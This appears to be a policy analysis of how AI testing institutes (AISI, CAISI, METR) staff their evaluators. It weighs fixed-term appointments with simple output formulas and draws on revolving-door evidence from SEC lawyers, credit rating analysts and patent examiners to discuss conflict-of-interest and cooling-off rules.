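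The list covers only people in senior pay bands whom AISI hired outside the normal open competition, so it doesn't show what share of the institute's staff are on fixed terms. The two-year limit seems to come from the method of hiring rather than from a belief that researchers should move on, because AISI recruited quickly by using an exception for temporary appointments. A researcher who wants to stay would presumably have to win the post in an open competition or get a further exception.

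Hiring by exception may be worth the lower output that comes with a shorter appointment. If AISI needs four months to fill a post by competition but only one by exception, a 24-month appointment by exception produces 84 percent of full output on the formula's other assumptions, compared with 89 percent for a five-year posting with a four-month vacancy. But the institute would also get people who would have taken another job during those four months.

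The 15 appointments will end between spring and autumn 2027 unless the institute extends them. AISI could therefore lose about 15 percent of its staff within months, including the people best placed to train successors. An institute can avoid this by staggering its rotating posts. If it has ten and fills five each year, it never loses more than five people at once, and each newcomer has colleagues who arrived a year earlier.

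The US government also offers two-year posts through its Tech Force, which recruits technology experts from the private sector. CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* reported that officials would test AI interviewers on Tech Force applicants. Applicants answer standard questions, and the software records their answers for hiring managers to review. This could shorten the wait before a first interview, though security checks would take as long as before. The programme recruits for technical work in general, so its results will provide little evidence about testing frontier models.

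Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wants the same approach at CAISSI, because the people it needs can earn more elsewhere. At the July 2026 hearing he called for "tours of duty" at the centre and said they would require more money, according to FedScoop.

### Whether short terms attract people who would refuse a permanent job

Kratsios's argument needs an extra step, because a person who loses money by working for the government loses it every year. Chloe, the hypothetical candidate with an outside offer of $500,000, valued the mission at $100,000 a year. A government salary of $200,000 leaves her $200,000 worse off each year, whether she stays two years or ten. She will accept a term of *T* years only if she also gets a one-off benefit, *B*, from having served, such as useful contacts, knowledge of how government works, or the satisfaction of having done her share. The condition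 is

*B ≥ T × (V − W − m)*

*B* has to be worth at least $400,000 to her for a two-year term and $1 million for a five-year term. A short term can therefore attract someone who would never plan a career in government.

But Chloe could get the same result by accepting a permanent job and resigning after two years. A permanent post also gives her the choice to stay, so on this reasoning it should be at least as attractive. Fixed terms have an advantage only if something else comes with them. Her present employer might promise to keep her job open for two years but not indefinitely. She might feel that leaving a permanent post early would let her colleagues down. Or the government might be able to hire her faster on a temporary contract, as AISI can, or pay her more.

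Nobody appears to have compared applications for the same AI oversight job with and without a fixed term. The AISI recruits who saw their work as a tour of duty might have accepted permanent posts too. Internal audit offers a partial comparison. Burton, Starliper and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of using the internal audit function as a management training*, studied whether the promise of a later management job helps companies recruit internal auditors. They found that people believe other professionals look down on internal audit, which probably discourages applicants. A clear route to another job could make such a post easier to accept, but AI testing has less to gain from offering one because it does not have the same poor reputation.

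Fixed terms also put some people off. A researcher may not want to move her family from San Francisco to London for a job that ends in 24 months. A tester in her second year must look for her next job while she is still testing, and the developers she tests are among the most likely to offer her one.

### Fresh knowledge against long service

The strongest reason for short terms in AI is that testing methods go out of date. The formula can include this if a tester's output, after she has finished learning, falls by a share *d* of the full level each month compared with a newcomer who knows the latest methods. The share of full output becomes

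*(T − r/2 − d(T − r)²/2) / (T + v)*

The results below again assume that a new staff member takes six months to learn the job and that the post is vacant for four months. The yearly loss, in percentage points of full output, is 12 times *d*.

| Loss from outdated knowledge | Two-year posting | Three-year posting | Five-year posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 83% | 89% |
| 10 points a year | 70% | 73% | 70% |
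| 20 points a year | 65% | 64% | 51% |

With a loss of 10 points a year, a three-year posting is better than one of two or five years. With a loss of 20 points a year, two years is slightly better than three and much better than five. Even at that rate, a one-year posting would produce only 54 percent, because the tester would spend half the year learning.

However, these figures are calculated as if a tester learns nothing new after her first six months. A tester who works on each new model as it appears will learn many new methods on the job, and her employer can give her time to study the rest. If she spent one month in every twelve retraining and stayed fully up to date, a five-year posting would produce about 82 percent of full output, more than any posting in the table in which knowledge goes out of date. Retraining current staff would then be a better way to handle rapid change than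 replacing them.

Staff also gain some useful knowledge by staying in the job. A tester who has dealt with a lab for years knows which of its assurances proved reliable. Like the resident inspectors who saw patterns only after a couple of years, she may notice that several minor faults have the same cause.

Frontier labs publish little about how they train their newest models, so retraining can't teach staff those methods, and an institute may have to hire someone who has recently worked at a lab. Her inside knowledge will go out of date quickly once she leaves the lab, which makes a two-year post reasonable. Short terms make less sense for people who run the testing programme, keep its records and negotiate access with the labs, because most of what they know remains useful. Christ and colleagues' finding about stable leadership supports the same conclusion. An institute could keep its managers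 and test engineers in permanent posts and reserve short terms for recent lab researchers. AISI's 24-month appointments in 2025, however, included its heads of testing and alignment.

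## Moving between overseers and the companies they oversee

A tester on a 24-month AISI appointment may hope to work next for a lab she is testing. She might go easy on it, or she might work harder to show labs how good she is. "Revolving door" is economists' term for the movement of staff, in either direction, between an overseer and the organisations it oversees.

### Two accounts of how a future job affects an overseer

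In the pessimistic account, called "capture", companies offer jobs to overseers who have treated them leniently or who can still influence former colleagues, so overseers who want those jobs soften their judgments. In the optimistic account, called "regulatory schooling", companies want people who understand the rules and have proved their skill, so overseers who hope to move to a company learn the job thoroughly and enforce the rules firmly.

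Either could be right, depending on who is hiring. Farah, a hypothetical tester, has found a serious fault in one lab's model. If she describes it mildly, she has a 20 percent chance of a job offer from that lab and a 10 percent chance from each of its rivals. If she describes it accurately, her chance falls to 10 percent at that lab but rises to 15 percent at each rival, because her accuracy impresses them. With three rivals, she can expect 0.55 offers if she is accurate and 0.5 if she is mild. With only one rival, she can expect 0.25 offers if she is accurate and 0.3 if she is mild.

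If the capture hypothesis is right, overseers will be lenient towards the particular company they later join, especially shortly before they move and when companies are hiring. If the schooling hypothesis is right, overseers who later leave will be stricter or more accurate with every company, especially if the new job uses the same skills. The same overseer could be stricter or more accurate in general and still be lenient towards a future employer.

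Comparing overseers who leave with those who stay can mislead about how job prospects affect their work. Able people do better work and get more job offers, even if the prospect of an offer never changes how hard they try. An overseer who admires a company may also judge it kindly, without trying to win a job there, and later join it.

### Lawyers at the SEC

Lawyers at the SEC, the American financial regulator, can earn far more at law firms that defend companies against it. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 58 percent were still at the SEC and 31 percent had joined private law firms. The researchers judged how tough enforcement was by how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and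 whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

Lawyers who later joined law firms collected more than their colleagues in cases with damages, but did not differ on criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The results were clearer for those who joined firms that specialised in SEC work. For each additional case in the sample that a lawyer's future firm had defended, damages were 28 percent higher, criminal proceedings 6.8 percent more likely and charges against the chief executive 7.4 percent more likely. This fits the schooling account, because these firms have the most use for lawyers who are good at SEC cases.

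There were also some signs of capture. On a few measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when the firms they joined already employed many former SEC staff.

Court records don't show which cases the SEC decided not to bring. An SEC lawyer who wanted to help a future employer could argue for dropping an investigation without the public ever knowing. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

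Evidence from bank regulators gives some support to the schooling explanation. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more people both joined and left regulators when enforcement was intense. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, one would expect people to leave mostly when enforcement was slack.

### Credit rating analysts

Rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Investment banks want high ratings for the securities they sell, and they also hire many of the agencies' analysts. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) linked the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings they gave between 2000 and 2009. Of these analysts, 27 percent later joined a prestigious bank whose securities Moody's rated, and 13 percent joined one whose securities they had rated themselves.

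A separate team at Moody's later revised the ratings, which gave Kempf a measure of accuracy that the original analyst could not control. Analysts one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78 percent more likely to be hired by one of these banks, an increase of 5.5 percentage points.

Kempf tested whether the prospect of a job made analysts more accurate. She used sudden changes in banks' demand for staff and the departures of colleagues who had started in the same year but rated different kinds of securities. Both methods track changes in the same analyst's work, so lasting differences in talent cannot explain the results. When an analyst's chance of being hired rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38 to 44 percent.

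But analysts who were generous to a particular bank were also more likely to get a job there. Being generous to banks in general did not help. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found a similar pattern by comparing analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. Before changing jobs, analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of other companies they rated.

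The inflation was modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation in ratings, and seems to have come late. According to deHaan and colleagues, an earlier version of the study found that these analysts tended to be tough until their last year. Lourie (2019), in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, found a similar pattern among share analysts, whose forecasts, price targets and recommendations were biased in the year before they joined a company they covered.

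### Patent examiners

The strongest evidence of capture among government staff comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave to join law firms that file inventors' applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners.

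Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. The result held when Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated applications from the future employer and from other firms, so it doesn't just reflect some examiners being more lenient. The patent office also assigns applications roughly at random within each specialty, which leaves examiners little chance to pick easy cases from a favoured firm.

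A patent examiner who hopes to live in Chicago has a reason to please several firms there, since she cannot know which will have a vacancy. Examiners who later left to work for a firm granted 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to other firms in the same postal district as that employer. They also favoured firms near the university where they had studied, an area where they often later found work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not favour firms near their old universities.

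The favours seem to have produced worse patents. Later inventors cited a patent 21 to 27 percent less often if the firm that obtained it went on to hire the examiner. The effect on grants was also strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, as we would expect from regulatory capture.

### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict partly because the studies make different comparisons. The study by deHaan and colleagues compared leavers with stayers across all their work, which mostly detects skill, and found that leavers were tougher. Tabakovic and Wollmann found leniency when they compared how the same person treated a future employer and other companies, a method that mostly detects favours. Kempf made both kinds of comparison and found both patterns.

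Who does the hiring also matters. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC does not pay the damages itself, and tough SEC enforcement brings it more clients. By contrast, a firm that files patent applications gains directly when an examiner approves one.

A future employer can reward only the work it can see. The results of SEC cases are public, and later revisions expose bad credit ratings. The cover sheet of each patent office letter names both the examiner and the law firm, so the firm knows who granted a patent. Whether the examiner judged the invention well becomes clear only years later, if at all, so examiners get more credit for granting patents than for judging them correctly.

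An AI tester is somewhere in between. The lab whose model she tests may see all her findings, but its rivals see only what her institute publishes. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models list several weaknesses that AISI found. This shows other labs the institute's skill, but not necessarily any one tester's. Publishing reports under the testers' own names would let other labs see who does good work. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so its staff have less chance to build a reputation this way.

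Labs also need to hire people who are good at finding faults, so a tester has a good reason to find as many as she can. But a lab may prefer that she play them down, so she could find many faults and understate how serious they are. Researchers who only counted faults would then think she was stricter than she was.

### What cooling-off periods prevent

A cooling-off period restricts what officials may do for a set time after leaving. The main American version lets senior officials take a new job but bars them from contacting their former agency on anyone else's behalf for a year. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC for its clients in his first year. But according to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes.

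Such a rule mainly prevents people from selling their contacts while those contacts are fresh. It does much less about leniency before the move, because the company can still offer the job as a reward. Banning people from joining the companies they oversaw would deal with that more directly, but it would amount to a pay cut for recruits. If a tester stays for *T* years and then has to wait *c* years before taking a job that pays *V*, earning only *A* in the meantime, the rule costs her

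*c × (V − A) / T*

for each year of service. A one-year wait for a lab job paying $500,000, spent at a university on $200,000, would cost $150,000 a year over a two-year posting. That would cancel most of AISI's top salary of about $195,000. Over ten years the cost would be only $30,000 a year, so a ban does the most damage to the short tours of duty that governments use to attract lab researchers.

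Even the weaker American rule changes how officials behave. It applies only to those whose basic salary reaches a threshold, $172,400 in 2021, so an official can avoid it by staying just below. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined the records of 22 million federal employees and found unusually many people just under the threshold in 33 agencies. They estimate that 49 percent of staff in those agencies responded to the rule, giving up an average of $6,400 a year to stay below the threshold.

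Other explanations for the clustering are hard to defend. SEC staff were exempt from the rule until 2013 and began to cluster only after it applied to them. The officials who clustered had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues early on, but accepted fewer promotions as they approached the threshold. They were also more likely to leave government and, if they left, to become lobbyists. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff did the same after a 2007 law introduced a similar threshold.

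SEC lawyers above the threshold also brought more enforcement actions once the restriction covered them. This is evidence for capture at the SEC, where deHaan and colleagues mostly found the opposite. Kalmenovitz and colleagues observed how lawyers responded when their outside prospects got worse, which is a better test of incentives than comparing lawyers who left with those who stayed. But their study covers a later period and different kinds of cases.

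Changing the length of the ban would apparently make little difference. By the 2023 estimates, extending it to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 percent, while abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7 percent and recruitment by 0.2 percent. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the research, puts the effects of abolition at almost 3 percent for leniency and 0.07 percent for recruitment. The effects are small partly because officials can avoid the rule by refusing a pay rise. They are a poor guide to the effects of an outright ban on joining a lab, under which an AI tester would lose far more.

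The current rule would cover almost none of CAISI's testers. Under the legal formula, the threshold is about $197,000 in 2026, counting only basic pay. But if Congress lifted the centre's pay ceiling, as it did at the SEC, highly paid testers would cross the threshold. Some might then turn down part of the pay rise meant to keep them.

### Moves between labs and evaluators

Nobody seems to have published a count of moves between labs and the bodies that test them, but well-known cases exist in both directions. Paul Christiano led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, then founded the nonprofit from which METR grew, and later became head of AI safety at the American centre. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI, as had AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, and its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving.

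Others have gone from oversight to the labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American centre, joined Anthropic in 2025. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had come from evaluators: Tomek Korbak from AISI and Mikita Balesni from Apollo Research. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before AISI, so he moved from a lab to an evaluator and back to a lab within a few years.

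Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, probably made the shortest move from overseer to company. In January 2026 he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to be independent of the company's investors and has the power to choose most of the company's directors. According to Anthropic, he stepped down that summer to join the company. He leads its policy work and government relations as chief global affairs officer, according to Social Science Space (2026). There is no sign that he was lenient as a trustee. But the possibility of an executive job gives trustees an incentive to be lenient even if they cannot own shares. A waiting period would remove that incentive.

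Labs will probably want more former overseers as governments write more rules. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that companies appoint 10.3 to 28.9 percent more former regulators after a large increase in the restrictions they face. This suggests that companies hire former regulators partly for their knowledge of the rules.

### Collin Burns's four days at CAISI

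In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He started on a Monday and was out by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), summarising a Washington Post report based on unnamed sources, attributes his departure to White House concern about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting bitterly with the administration.

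In the department's gentler account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), it picked someone else while Burns was still completing his entry formalities, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office during Donald Trump's first term. Mitchell reported in July that Fall had resigned too, which left the head of CAISI's parent agency as acting director.

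It is unclear how much stock Burns had in his former employers or what he gave up to take the post. Federal officials commit a crime if they work on a matter that affects their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption. The usual exemption for holdings of up to $15,000 covers publicly traded shares, and Anthropic was still private. A director could hardly avoid decisions that affected the company, so he would have had little choice but to sell any Anthropic shares he owned. He would also have lost any that had not vested.

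Officials who must sell their shares can ask for a certificate that lets them defer tax on the gain, but they get no compensation if the price later rises. A funding round in February 2026 valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and Semafor later reported that the company could be worth around $1 trillion when it lists. Someone who sold $5 million of shares at the February price would have missed about $8 million in further gains at a $1 trillion valuation, ignoring dilution from any new shares. A person dismissed on the fourth day could not buy the shares back on the same terms.

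Other lab researchers considering a government post will presumably notice this. They may give up money for two years of useful work, but not for a job that could end in a week because of where they used to work.

The concern about past employers has some basis, since someone who spent years at a lab may share its assumptions and have friends there. But the evidence that this affects decisions is weak. In a smaller set of SEC cases, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private law firms and other lawyers. The reported objection to Burns was about an employer that the White House was fighting, not about whether he would be too lenient with the industry.

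### The rules at AISI, CAISSI and METR

An ordinary conflict rule could have dealt with Burns's past without removing him. Federal officials must generally stay out of specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. But the centre tests only a few companies, so its director would have had to hand over some of his most important decisions, including those about Anthropic's Mythos model, which was among the most pressing cases of the spring.

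AISI's staff come under the rules of the British civil service, while METR, as a private employer, mostly makes its own.

| Conflict | AISI | CAISSI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in a lab | Staff declare relevant holdings, and the department can tell them to sell | Staff may not work on matters that affect the company, so they usually sell | METR's own policy |
| Recent job at a lab | Managers decide what the person may work on | One year away from specific matters involving the lab, unless authorised | METR's own policy |
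| Next job at a lab | Staff may need permission, for up to two years after leaving if senior | Staff may join at once but face limits on representing the lab to the government | Staff may join at once |

CAISI has the strictest rules for people arriving from a lab, and AISI has the strictest for people leaving to join one. A junior British tester who has dealt officially with a lab would generally have to apply to her department before accepting a job there, and the department could impose a delay or bar her from certain work. But the government has few ways to enforce these conditions after she leaves. An American tester must stop working on a company's models once she starts discussing a job with it, but can become a researcher there the day after she leaves government.

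METR does not accept payment from the companies it assesses, but this does not change the incentives of a tester who wants OpenAI to hire her next year. METR could do little to stop her from moving, because California law makes agreements not to work for another company unenforceable. It could still take her off a lab's tests while she is applying there.

The AI Security Institute also takes people on secondment, according to its careers page, which does not list the organisations that lend them. The original employer normally keeps a secondee's job open. A secondee from a university would raise few concerns, but one from a lab would know throughout that she was going back to the company, so selling her shares or observing a waiting period afterwards would not make her independent of it.

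### Whether oversight can do without people from the labs

The labs have more than enough people to staff the evaluators. Jasmine Wang's guess at the share of lab staff who signed the July open letter implies that the labs employ about 14,000 to 17,000 people. AISI and METR have about 130 between them, and CAISSI has less than a third as many as AISI, according to Transformer. Even if a third of those jobs required lab experience, the evaluators would need about 50 people from the labs, or less than 0.4 percent of the labs' staff.

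Institutes could probably fill most posts without hiring from labs. Security specialists can attack a model's safeguards, and university statisticians can judge whether a test result is reliable. AISI's interim director, appointed in September 2025, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, where he had been chief AI officer. But outsiders lack inside knowledge of how labs train their newest models, and a team without it might accept a lab's explanation for an odd result too easily. An institute that refused to hire from labs would avoid some conflicts of interest but would be easier to fool.

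Stopping testers from leaving for the labs would be harder. Bank regulators, which have no such ban, already struggle to keep staff. According to Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, 88 percent of people who started in regulation in 1988 were still in it three years later, compared with 64 percent of those who started in 2008. The best educated tended to leave soonest.

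Kempf favours banning analysts only from joining companies they have recently rated, because a broader ban would remove more of their incentive to do good work. In banking, this leaves an analyst with plenty of other employers. But an AISI tester who has worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the past year would have few comparable employers left, so a narrow ban would restrict her almost as much as a broad one.

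CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that restrictions should vary with the agency and the new job. An institute could require a waiting period only for the few people who approve test results, and pay them while they wait. Engineers who only build testing tools could leave without waiting. If ten approvers left AISI for labs each year and each waited six months on its top salary of £145,000 a year, this would cost £725,000, about 1 percent of AISI's budget.

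For everyone else, the institute could check their past work instead of restricting their next job. Rating analysts favoured their future employers shortly before they left, so when a tester leaves for a lab, a colleague could repeat a sample of the tests she ran on that lab's models in her last year. If testers knew about these checks in advance, they would also have less reason to understate a fault, since their new employer would soon learn that a colleague had found something they missed.
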